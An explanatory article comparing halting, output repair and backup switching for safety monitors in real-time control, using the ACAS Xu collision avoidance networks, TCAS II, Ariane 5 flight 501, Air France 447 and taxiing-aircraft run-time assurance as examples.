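# Repairing outputs versus halting computation in real-time safety-critical control

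## What does it mean to halt a controller or to repair its output?

A controller is a computer program that steers a physical system, which engineers call the plant, such as an aircraft, a car or the arm of a disk drive. It reads sensors, computes a command and sends it to a motor, a valve or a control surface, repeating this cycle at a fixed rate for as long as the system runs. Where a wrong command could kill people or destroy property, designers often add a monitor, a component that checks the controller or the plant during operation and can respond to a problem in one of three ways. It can halt the controller, which stops all further output, repair the output by changing a command that breaks a rule into one that obeys it, or switch to a backup controller.

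When ordinary software runs into an impossible value, it usually stops with an error message, and the user loses some work. A moving machine keeps moving after its control program stops. For this reason, Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* that a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft should correct its outputs instead of aborting. How widely this argument applies depends on what "halting" means, since the word covers several different events.

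### The control loop

Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén, in *Computer Control*, divide the control loop into a few steps timed by a clock. At each tick, a sampler measures the plant (its position or speed, say) and a converter turns the measurement into a number. The control algorithm computes a command from this number and any values stored from earlier rounds. A second converter turns the command into a physical signal, such as a voltage. A hold circuit then supplies the plant's input until the next command arrives; the most common kind keeps the signal constant.

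The control period is the fixed time between one command and the next, and all the computing has to fit inside it. Wittenmark and colleagues show why its length matters with a program that positions the arm of a disk drive. With a period of 0.3, in the scaled time units of their example, the arm moves almost exactly as it would under a continuous analogue controller. With a period of 1.4, the same program makes the loop unstable, but a different program they designed for that period works well. The instability therefore comes from a mismatch between the program and the rate at which its commands arrive, so a missing command can be a fault even if every other command is correct.

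In a plain control loop, the command goes straight from the controller to the plant. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a mechanism between the two that receives the plant's current state and the main controller's command, then passes on either that command or a substitute. It is designed first to keep the plant within its safety limits, and then to stay as close to the original command as those limits allow. The main controller may be a neural network, a conventional program or a human pilot, because the mechanism needs only the state and the command, not how the command was produced. Architectures of this kind are called run-time assurance. A monitor can also sit beside the loop and check, for instance, that commands arrive on time, but to change anything it needs a way to act on the path between controller and plant.

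### One faulty command, three responses

Suppose a controller rolls an aircraft by moving its ailerons, with commands from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). The aircraft is banking slightly to the right, the last command was 0.2, and the correct next command is −0.3, to level the wings. Because of a programming error, the controller computes 3.

If the monitor halts the computation, neither the 3 nor any other new command reaches the ailerons. The hold circuit keeps the old command of 0.2 in place, so the aircraft keeps rolling gently to the right. This is harmless for one control period, which may last a few hundredths of a second in flight control, but after several seconds without a new command the bank may be steep.

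Output repair acts within the same control step. Its simplest form is clamping, which replaces a command outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. For a range of −1 to 1, Hobbs and colleagues write it as max(−1, min(1, *u*)), where *u* is the command. Clamping turns the 3 into a 1, which the ailerons can carry out. But a command of 1 means full right, which is worse for this aircraft than the stale 0.2 that halting left in place. Clamping ensures only that a command is within its range. To do better, a repair also needs a rule about the plant, such as a maximum bank angle, and a way to work out which commands will keep the aircraft within it.

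With switching, the monitor disengages the main controller and a trusted backup supplies the commands. The backup here could be a short program that only levels the wings. It reads the same sensors, computes a command close to −0.3, and keeps supplying commands in the following periods. The aircraft loses whatever else the main controller was doing, such as following a route. Switching can also disturb the flight. *Flight guidance system* (2022), a US Federal Aviation Administration airworthiness rule for autopilots and similar equipment, allows no more than a "minor transient" in the flight path when the system, one of its modes or a sensor is engaged or switched.

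How well each response works in this example depends on how long the gap lasts, what the repair takes into account, and what the backup can do.

### Three things called halting

In the narrowest sense, halting a controller means aborting one computation. The program raises an exception, an error signal that breaks off its normal run, or the operating system kills the task. Commands may still reach the plant without interruption, because another computer may be doing the same work or the task may restart in time for the next period. A column in Communications of the ACM on what carmakers could learn from aviation gives an example from the automatic landing systems of the early 1970s. The Douglas DC-10 had two channels, each with paired computers that disconnected on a failure. The system had to keep working for the few minutes of approach and landing with no single point of failure, so it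 was designed to continue the landing if one computer dropped out. The FAA applied similar reasoning to fly-by-wire controls, in which computers stand between the pilot and the control surfaces. Losing one channel is much less serious than losing *all* of them on one flight, which the agency wanted to be "extremely improbable", according to a 1974 memo quoted in the column. It had accepted one chance in a billion per flight hour as meeting that standard.

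Disengaging a function goes further. When an autopilot disconnects, its computers may still be working properly, but their output no longer moves the aircraft. Pilots routinely do this on purpose, and the current US code, in the eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, requires quick disengagement controls for the autopilot and the automatic thrust within reach of each pilot. An autopilot can also disconnect without a command, and *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect*, a guidance article for flight crews, lists among the causes a failed sensor unit, a jammed control surface, the activation of the low-speed warning and a pilot's push on the stick against the autopilot. The same article says such an event should not by itself create an emergency, because pilots should be ready to fly by hand in every phase of flight. The event is a halt for the autopilot, but if a pilot is ready to take over, it is closer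 to a switch to a backup controller for the aircraft as a whole.

Halting can also mean stopping the machine, as when a car brakes to rest. Halting in this sense requires the most from the controller, although it sounds the safest. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop. With a control period of 20 milliseconds, the steering and braking controllers must deliver 250 usable commands in that time, on a road that may bend or have other cars on it. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, a road vehicle can pull off the road after a malfunction, whereas a fly-by-wire aircraft needs its controls for the whole flight, but the car's control system must still work correctly until the car reaches a safe place. Aborting the steering computation at the first sign of trouble could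 therefore prevent the car from stopping safely.

### Safe states and fault tolerance

A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without unacceptable risk. A car parked well off the road is normally in a safe state, but a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is not. An aircraft in flight cannot remain safe without working control, and it can reach a safe state only by landing.

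Engineers classify systems by how they behave after a fault. A fail-safe system stops performing its function and goes to a safe state. A fail-operational system keeps performing its function at full performance. A fail-degraded system keeps performing its function, but more slowly, less comfortably, or only for a limited time. The same car can be fail-operational after losing one of its three steering computers and fail-degraded after losing two, so each label applies only to a specific fault.

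Published work uses these terms more loosely. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) reports that work on automated driving uses them widely without defining them, that automotive safety standards largely do the same, and that the existing definitions are partly ambiguous. For example, the column in Communications of the ACM recommends a "limited functionality Fail-Operational" design for cars, which keeps just enough capability after a fault to reach a safe place. That design is fail-degraded under the definitions above. Two documents on "fail-operational" control may therefore be describing different requirements.

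A fail-silent component produces no output after a fault. This is useful for a single computer in a redundant set, because a silent computer cannot send wrong commands and the others can carry on. In highly automated driving, however, the driver no longer watches the traffic constantly. Schmid (2021) notes in a thesis on such driving that falling silent does not bring the whole car to a safe state, and concludes that these cars need fail-operational control with redundant hardware. The same silence might have been acceptable in a car with an attentive driver.

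### ACAS Xu, the running example

Much of the research on repairing the outputs of neural networks uses one system as its test case. ACAS Xu is the variant for uncrewed aircraft of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, a family of systems that advise an aircraft how to avoid another one, the intruder. It flew successfully in a test on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the part that handles horizontal manoeuvres. It has seven inputs:

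- the distance to the intruder
- the angle to the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The output is one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no manoeuvre is needed. The other four are weak left and weak right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns, at 3 degrees per second. The system issues an advisory every second, so its control period is one second.

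The developers worked out the advice in advance. They modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities, and computed a score for every advisory in every state on a large grid. In flight the system looks up the nearest grid point and takes the advisory with the best score. Since its sensors are imperfect, it actually does this for a handful of states in which the aircraft might be, weights each state's scores by how likely that state is, adds them up and picks the advisory with the best total. The scores of all five advisories therefore matter, and not only which one comes first. (Readers of the literature should watch the sign. In some papers the lowest score marks the best advisory; Leino and colleagues use the highest.)

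The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian and colleagues started from a version that its makers had downsampled by a factor of 180. It still held 600 million numbers and needed over 2 gigabytes, far more than the 120 megabytes or so that they thought older certified avionics could accommodate. They trained a neural network to imitate the table, which cut the storage to 2.4 megabytes but took fifty times as long to run, a serious defect in a system that may have to handle up to 30 intruders within one second. So they divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Only one network has to run for any given state, and the array was slightly faster than the table.

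It also did well in simulation. Over 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.451 in 10,000 with the final networks and 1.472 in 10,000 with the table, although the networks reversed the direction of a turn somewhat more often. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, which compared five of the 45 networks with the table state by state. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99 per cent of the states where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those where it calls for a turn. Not every mismatch is dangerous, since a weak left in place of a strong left counts as a disagreement, but disagreements are more common in the states where the advice matters most.

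Some of these errors break explicit rules. Researchers used *Reluplex* (2017), a tool that either proves a property of a network or finds an input that violates it, to check one such rule. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the network should either continue with weak left or give "clear of conflict". They found an input for which it did neither. A monitor that caught this error in flight could halt the network, leaving the aircraft without a new advisory for that second. It could instead repair the output by choosing whichever of the two permitted advisories had the better score. Clamping does not apply, because advisories are options, not quantities. The monitor could also switch to the original table for that state. Boniol and colleagues describe hybrid designs of this last kind, which store pieces of the table for regions where the network is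 known to be unreliable. They point out that each stored piece uses some of the memory that the networks were meant to save.

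## Why can an aircraft's collision avoidance system not simply stop?

Leino and colleagues reject halting for a system like ACAS Xu in a single sentence: for a real-time uncrewed system, they write, "aborting the computation is not acceptable". They give no argument for this. A full argument would need at least four premises:

1. The aircraft keeps moving when the system's output ceases.
2. What the aircraft does without that output is unsafe.
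3. No person or other system can take over in time.
4. The system can find a better output in time.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that halting is dangerous. The case for correcting the output also depends on premise 4, because if every available output is as dangerous as halting, halting may still be the least bad option. The four premises do not favour correction over a backup controller if the backup can deliver its advice within the same second.

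Premise 1 is the easiest to accept for an aircraft in flight, since even a hovering drone stays up only because its controller keeps adjusting the rotors. The premise fails on the ground, because if a parked aircraft's collision avoidance system is faulty, the operator can switch it off and have it repaired before take-off. The other three premises depend largely on how much time the aircraft has left, which control theory has exact terms to describe.

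### Within the limits now, and later

Hobbs and colleagues write each safety limit as a function φ of the state *x* (the positions and speeds, for instance) that must not fall below zero. The constraint set contains every state that meets all the limits at this moment:

*C*<sub>A</sub> = { *x* : φ<sub>i</sub>(*x*) ≥ 0 for every limit *i* }

A system can be in the constraint set and be certain to leave it a moment later. For example, a car two feet from a wall and driving towards it at 100 miles per hour is in the set because it has not hit anything. But it will reach the wall in 14 milliseconds, and to stop in time it would have to brake at about 167 times the acceleration of gravity.

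A safe set *C*<sub>S</sub> is a part of the constraint set that the system never leaves under a given control law. In symbols:

if *x*(*t*₀) is in *C*<sub>S</sub>, then *x*(*t*) is in *C*<sub>S</sub> for all *t* ≥ *t*₀

This property is called forward invariance. The size of the safe set can depend on the control law. The largest safe set achievable within the actuators' limits is the viability kernel, which contains exactly the states from which some available control can keep the system within its limits from then on. Without further qualification, "the safe set" means the viability kernel.

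For the car, let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed towards it and *a* the strongest braking. The constraint set is *d* ≥ 0. The safe set is *d* − *v*²/2*a* ≥ 0, because *v*²/2*a* is the stopping distance. Under full braking, *d* and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so a car that starts in the safe set stays there. With braking of 6 metres per second squared, as in the earlier example, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour needs to be at least about 550 feet from the wall to be in the safe set.

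If the braking program halts for *T* seconds while the car rolls on at constant speed, the margin *d* − *v*²/2*a* shrinks by *vT*. The car can still brake in time if its margin was at least *vT* before the halt. More generally, a system can halt safely if its uncommanded motion breaks no limit in the meantime and it is still in the safe set when the output resumes.

### Less than a second to contact

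Leino and colleagues use a rule about head-on encounters as their example. If the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network's top advice must not be "clear of conflict". The rule comes from the *Reluplex* paper, whose appendix defines the encounter. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and on a nearly opposite heading. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

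The two aircraft therefore approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. From 1,800 feet apart, they collide in at most 1,800/1,940 = 0.93 seconds. If a monitor aborts one computation, the next advisory comes one second later, after the collision, even if the program restarts instantly.

A corrected advisory would come too late as well. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the motion of the aircraft together with the networks. They define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft at the same altitude coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally. At 980 feet per second, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second shifts an aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet in 0.93 seconds. Even with the largest initial offset that the rule's angles allow, the two aircraft pass within 200 feet of each other. This calculation assumes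 that they are at the same altitude, the intruder flies straight, and the other aircraft starts turning at once. Under those assumptions, the encounter resembles the car at the wall. It is in the constraint set, since the aircraft are still more than 500 feet apart, but outside the safe set whichever of the five advisories the network gives.

The boundary of the safe set is much further out, at a range of roughly 8,600 feet. To miss the intruder by 500 feet at these speeds, the aircraft must begin its strong turn there, about 4.4 seconds before the two would meet. If a halt delays the turn by one second, the miss distance falls to about 300 feet, and a three-second delay reduces it to about 50 feet.

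The three-second restart time is an assumption and may be too short if the system loses its record of the intruder's movements. According to an FAA booklet, TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that US rules require on larger airliners, calculates the time to closest approach from several successive replies from the other aircraft's transponder. A computer that restarted without stored tracks would have to collect several replies again before it could give any advice.

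The same three-second restart would do little harm at long range. Bak and Tran take the operating range of ACAS Xu as 60,760 feet, or ten nautical miles, and the highest speed of either aircraft as 1,200 feet per second. If both aircraft fly head-on at that speed, an intruder at the edge of the range is 25 seconds away. The aircraft could wait for the restart and still have ample time to turn.

How urgent a correction is therefore depends on where the networks make their errors. *Reluplex* checked the head-on rule on 42 networks, and it held on all of them. The violations it found were in less urgent situations. One was the error after a "weak left" advisory described earlier, where the intruder was behind the aircraft, flying in nearly the same direction, with 100 seconds left until the two would lose their vertical separation. Another rule required that "clear of conflict" never be the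 worst-ranked advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, although *Reluplex* reports that this behaviour was later found to be acceptable. Those intruders were more than 55,900 feet away, so even a head-on meeting would have been over 40 seconds off. In either case, aborting one computation would have used up one second of the fairly long time available.

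These violations alone do not seem to justify the claim that aborting is unacceptable, but rules about single outputs miss some dangerous errors. In Bak and Tran's model, the original networks led to near mid-air collisions in some cases, even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that only flew straight. These near collisions result from sequences of advisories, each of which may satisfy the rules.

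### Silence is also an output

Under "clear of conflict", the aircraft keeps its course, which Bak and Tran model as a turn rate of zero. An aircraft that receives no advisory also holds its course, unless it has another reason to turn. So if a monitor detects a wrong "clear of conflict" at 8,600 feet and halts the network, the aircraft continues on the same path that the wrong advice would have produced. This conclusion is an inference from how the advisories work, not an experimental result, and it supports Leino and colleagues for this kind of error.

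For other errors, giving no advisory may be better than giving the wrong one. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that an incorrect advisory could send an aircraft towards the intruder. If a monitor halts the network and the aircraft flies straight on, it may pass the intruder at a greater distance than if it had followed the advisory. Halting then works like a crude correction that replaces every suspect advisory with "hold course".

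The effect also depends on how the autopilot treats a missing advisory. It could keep following the last one it received, just as the hold circuit in a control loop keeps the last command. For a second or two this might be the best default, because the system issued that advisory to avoid the same intruder. After 30 seconds, however, a strong turn would have changed the aircraft's heading by 90 degrees. How to handle a missing advisory is a design decision, so premise 2 can be true of one installation and false of another with the same neural network.

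Designers deliberately keep collision avoidance systems silent in some situations. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017), guidance for companies installing the system, requires TCAS II to suppress all its spoken alerts below 400 feet above the ground in a descent and below 600 feet in a climb. It also stays quiet at higher altitudes while a windshear or ground proximity alarm is sounding, according to the FAA booklet. The ground or the wind may be the more immediate danger, and a second spoken instruction to climb or descend could make things worse. Outside these exceptions, silence counts as a failure. Under the FAA guidance, designers are to prevent missing advisories as well as incorrect ones, and a late advisory counts as missing.

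Premise 2 holds more widely for flight control than for collision avoidance. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, NASA sponsored research on computerised flight control in the 1970s so that airliners could use statically unstable designs, which save fuel. Such an aircraft tends to move further from its set attitude after a disturbance, so it needs computer control to remain stable. If all its flight control computers stop, it is soon in danger, even in an empty sky. If only its collision avoidance system stops, the aircraft flies on steadily, which is harmless as long as nothing is in its way.

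### What happens when TCAS II fails

TCAS II, used on crewed aircraft, does halt itself, so it directly tests premise 3. Its monitoring software runs whenever the system has power and checks both the processor and the data arriving from other equipment, such as the aircraft's own altitude. When the software detects a fault, it alerts the pilot and may disable some or all of the system's functions, according to the FAA booklet. It restores them once the fault has gone. On new installations, FAA guidance requires a yellow or amber message in the pilots' primary field of view when the system has failed or is in standby.

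This design is acceptable because other protections remain. The guidance describes TCAS II as a supplement to the pilot, who has the primary responsibility for avoiding mid-air collisions. Air traffic controllers also keep aircraft apart, and the crew can look out of the window. TCAS II can issue an avoidance manoeuvre against any aircraft whose transponder reports its altitude. If one aircraft's TCAS II fails but its transponder keeps working, an intruder with a working TCAS II can still detect it and climb or descend out of the way, although the two systems can no longer agree on complementary manoeuvres. A transponder failure would remove that protection too, and the guidance requires a separate alert for it.

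The failure alert also makes halting better than a wrong all-clear. TCAS II's "clear of conflict" announcement means that the other aircraft is moving away and the crew should return to their assigned flight path. If the announcement is wrong, the crew may stop looking for the intruder or even turn back towards it. An amber failure message prompts an attentive crew to keep looking for the intruder and stay away from it. The two outputs lead to the same path on an aircraft without a pilot, but a pilot's response can make the paths differ.

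The pilot's ability to take over in time depends on when the system fails. TCAS II issues its avoidance instructions, called resolution advisories, 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. It allows the pilot 5 seconds to begin the manoeuvre, or 2.5 seconds if it later strengthens or reverses the advice. If the system fails in quiet cruise, the crew has time to notice the message, tell the controller and watch for traffic, but ten seconds before a collision they have very little time to find the other aircraft and choose a manoeuvre.

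The other protections are also weakest when the crew needs TCAS II. The FAA booklet traces TCAS to the search for a last resort when air traffic control fails to keep aircraft apart, so the controller's protection may already have failed by then. US procedures weaken it somewhat further. Once an aircraft begins to follow a resolution advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for its standard separation from other aircraft. That responsibility returns when, for example, the aircraft is back at its assigned altitude. The controller still passes on traffic information and safety alerts, but if TCAS II halts halfway through the manoeuvre, the crew has to complete it using the last advice and whatever they can see.

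For crewed aircraft, then, premise 3 is false during most of a flight and may become true in the last seconds of an encounter. An uncrewed aircraft reaches that point earlier because it has nobody on board to look outside, and a remote pilot has to learn of the failure, understand the situation and send a command over a data link. The controller and the intruder's own TCAS II may still be able to help, so the premise is not true of every encounter, even for uncrewed aircraft. Still, Leino and colleagues need to restrict their claim to uncrewed aircraft, because otherwise the ordinary behaviour of TCAS II would be a counterexample.

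### Can the system find something better in time?

Computing time is not the main difficulty for premise 4. Leino and colleagues propose a correction that reorders the network's scores to satisfy the rules. In their tests on three datasets, one of them from ACAS Xu, it added 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds. This is negligible compared with a control period of one second, although an aircraft's certified computer may be slower than the hardware they used.

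It is harder to know whether the new output is better. The head-on rule forbids one advisory and permits all four turns. It does not specify which turn to make, so the choice depends on the network's ranking, which has just put a forbidden advisory first. The second choice may still be good, since an error in one score does not imply an error in the others. But the method guarantees only that the output obeys the rules, and left and right turns can both obey the head-on rule even if only one leads away from the intruder. At 1,500 feet and these speeds, neither turn prevents a near mid-air collision.

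A system can be worth having even if it is sometimes wrong. The FAA booklet reports that safety studies of TCAS II concluded it would cause some near mid-air collisions, but that the total would be less than a tenth of the number without it. By the same standard, a correction that sometimes chose the wrong turn could be worthwhile if it prevented many more collisions than it caused. Establishing this requires simulated or real encounters, because it cannot be determined from the number of rules satisfied.

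Where the network is known to be wrong, the hybrid designs described earlier use stored answers from the full advisory table instead of the network's second choice. In the designs Christensen and colleagues preferred, the network gave the right advisory for at least 97 per cent of the data, and a small lookup table, which they call a safety net, covered the rest. The output therefore matches the full table at every point of the grid, which is a stronger guarantee than obedience to a few rules. However, they tested the method on simplified open-source versions of the collision avoidance systems. The horizontal version fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and the state spaces of the full systems are up to four orders of magnitude larger.

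The method of Leino and colleagues also finds no output in states where two rules contradict each other, which can happen at a single point. Suppose one rule applies up to a certain value of an input and requires "weak left" to rank above "weak right", while another applies from that value upwards and requires the reverse. Both rules apply at the value itself, and no ranking can satisfy them. The corrected network then returns a special symbol in place of its scores. A well-written set of rules should avoid such contradictions, but in case one remains, the designer must decide beforehand whether the aircraft will hold its course, continue its last turn or follow a backup.

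## Where has stopping worked, and where has it failed?

The designers of the Ariane 5 rocket set its navigation computers to shut down if a program encountered a value it could not handle. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, two of them shut down within about a twentieth of a second of each other. The rocket veered off its path and broke up about 39 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine. The shutdown was one cause among several, and the same rule would have been sensible for a different kind of fault.

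### Ariane 5 flight 501

A rocket's main computer steers by swivelling the engine nozzles, so it needs data on which way the rocket is pointing. On Ariane 5, these data came from an inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The rocket carried two such units with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran on standby so that the main computer could switch to it.

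*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, traces the loss to one number, the "horizontal bias". It indicated how precisely the inertial reference unit was aligned, and it grew with the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignition sequence began, the program tried to convert the number from 64-bit floating point to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The value was too large, so the program raised an exception.

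The developers had identified seven variables at risk of such errors and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent and believed that these values had either a physical limit or a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data.

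The specification then required three actions after any exception: report the failure on the data bus, store the circumstances in memory, and shut down the processor. The standby unit shut down first. The active unit followed in the next 72-millisecond cycle, so the main computer had nothing to switch to. The active unit still sent a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system fired.

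The misread data determined how the rocket was lost, but it would probably have been lost anyway. If the active unit had sent nothing, the main computer would still have lacked attitude data for the rest of the ascent. Restarting the unit would not have helped, because it could not easily recalculate its attitude in flight. Lions considers the loss of the mission inevitable once both units had failed.

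All four premises of the argument against halting were true here. The rocket kept moving, it could not fly safely without attitude data, and no other system could supply them. A better output was also available, since both units' hardware still worked and their computers could have kept sending their best estimate of the attitude. The failed calculation belonged to a function that aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after liftoff. Ariane 4 had kept this function running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could restart quickly after a late hold in the countdown, a feature it used once, in 1989. Judging from the board's account, clamping the number to 32,767 would have been enough, because nothing in flight depended on the resulting wrong value.

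The board's recommendations allowed an unneeded calculation to stop, but not the unit that supplies the rocket's attitude. Its first recommendation was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, which would have prevented the accident. It also advised the project to consider confining exceptions to single tasks, so that an error in one calculation would not end all the others. But it wanted no sensor to be allowed "to stop sending best effort data".

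The board wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal", but its formal statement of cause was broader. It attributed the failure to specification and design errors in the unit's software, which the project's reviews and tests had not been adequate to detect. The unit's specification did not contain the Ariane 5 trajectory. The project had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead. Simulations with the real units could have revealed the error.

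The shutdown rule came from a habit of designing for random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit after such a failure makes sense because its twin is very probably healthy. A design error, however, is present in both units and can make both fail at once. The recommendation to keep sending best-effort data also has a drawback, because a unit with a broken gyroscope could send figures that look as good as those of its healthy twin. Best-effort data would therefore need a label that indicates to the main computer how reliable they are.

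### Air France flight 447

Nothing could take over in the Ariane case, but Air France flight 447 had two pilots at the controls. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The aircraft's systems detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, and the autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected.

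The flight control computers kept running and changed from their normal mode to "alternate law", which still moves the control surfaces as the pilots command but no longer prevents the pilots from raising the nose too far. The surfaces moved consistently with the pilots' inputs throughout the flight. Only the automatic guidance and part of the protection had halted.

The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly normally. It stalled, meaning that the airflow over its wings no longer produced enough lift, and fell into the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection. The fault that started this was brief, with the left-hand speed display wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for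 at most 61 seconds.

BEA describes the accident as a succession of events, and the autopilot's disconnection is only part of the first:

- The speed measurements became inconsistent, which caused the disconnection and the change to alternate law.
- Inappropriate control inputs destabilised the flight path.
- The crew did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it.
- The second pilot noticed the deviation late, and the pilot flying corrected it too little.
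- The crew did not recognise that the aircraft was approaching a stall, and did not react at once.
- They never diagnosed the stall itself, so they did not try to recover from it.

The explanations include the pilots' surprise, their lack of training in manual flying at high altitude, and the absence of a clear message that the computers had detected inconsistent speeds. Earlier crews had also repeatedly failed to apply the procedure, but the industry's feedback had not revealed this.

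The case bears mostly on premise 3, that no person or other system can take over in time. The premise was nominally false, because two qualified pilots were in their seats. But the safety model assumed that any crew would first keep the aircraft under control and then quickly work out what was wrong, and this crew did neither. Having someone within reach of the controls is therefore not enough to provide a working backup, particularly if the handover is the first sign of trouble.

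The autopilot could not safely have continued as before on false speeds, but a more limited output might have been better than none. The procedure required little more than suitable pitch and thrust settings, and before the disconnection the aircraft had been cruising steadily with its nose about 2.5 degrees up. A simple function that held pitch and thrust for a minute might have been enough until the speed readings recovered. This is a judgement in hindsight, and designers would have to prove that such a function could still rely on the remaining sensors.

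The stall warning also stopped during the same flight, though this has received less attention in arguments about automation. The warning depended on the measured angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. By design, the computers rejected this measurement when the measured speed was below 60 knots. After sounding continuously for 54 seconds, the warning therefore stopped while the angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot flying later pushed the nose down, as he should have, the speeds became valid and the warning resumed. BEA lists the 60-knot limit among its findings but not among the causes. Still, although rejecting a doubtful measurement is a standard precaution, here it silenced the warning during the worst part of the stall, which made the situation seem to be improving.

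### Robots and taxiing aircraft

Stopping works best where the machine can safely stay where it stops. In a factory, a light curtain or laser scanner that detects a person near a robot arm triggers a protective stop. Machine safety standards define three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately and leaves the brakes to hold the arm. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the controller has brought the arm to rest, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the arm to rest under control, but leaves the power on afterwards. Categories 1 and 2 need a working controller during the stop, like the braking car described earlier, but category 0 does not.

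The sensor has to be far enough from the arm for the stop to finish before the person arrives. The usual formula for this distance is

*S* = *K* · *T* + *C*

where *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, *T* the total time from detection to standstill, and *C* an allowance for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it reacts. With a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and half a second to stop, the distance is 0.8 metres plus the allowance. The first term is again a speed multiplied by a delay, as in the margin a car loses while its braking program is halted. But here the designer can choose the distance in advance and bolt the sensor to the floor.

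Even in a factory, stopping a robot does not always make it safe. An arm that has pinned someone against a wall keeps pinning them when it stops, so workers need a way to move it without motor power. A gripper that loses its vacuum may drop what it is carrying. Factories are also unusually controlled environments. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report on a seminar of safety experts, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) note that separate safety functions without AI can reduce the risks of AI-based ones in such environments. They doubt that these solutions would adapt easily to more open environments.

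An aircraft on the ground is closer to the factory robot than to an aircraft in the air. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a neural network guides a taxiing aircraft. The network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and the steering follows that estimate. The demonstration ran on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the research project Assured Autonomy.

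Three monitors independently estimate the cross-track error, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline. The preferred monitor adds up velocity measurements from GPS. The second finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate. Its estimate also resets the GPS monitor's position. The third adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors, starting from the best estimate of the other two, and is used when neither is available. A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then gives one of three commands: normal, slow or halt.

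The middle command, to slow down, is crucial because an aircraft at half the speed needs only a quarter of the distance to stop with the same braking. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reach higher confidence, after which the aircraft may not need to stop. Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, which helps the system decide when to return to normal speed. The contingency manager considers both the aircraft's present position and where it would come to rest, so it can intervene while the aircraft can still stop on the paved surface. This is the same idea as staying inside the safe set.

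Cofer used badly trained networks to provoke errors. One was trained only on morning images and steered at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. In the runs he presents, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These are individual runs without failure rates, so they show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would fail. Another stated aim was to avoid needless stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft could obstruct one that is landing.

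The monitor could switch to another network instead of halting. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes a simulation of a similar taxiing task with two networks. One was better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the camera lens, while the other was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor switches to whichever network suits the conditions, or to a trusted fallback if neither does. To prevent rapid switching back and forth, one example rule requires poor image quality to last at least ten seconds before a switch. That delay may be acceptable for a taxiing aircraft when fog thickens gradually, but it would have taken all the available time in the previous section's head-on encounter.

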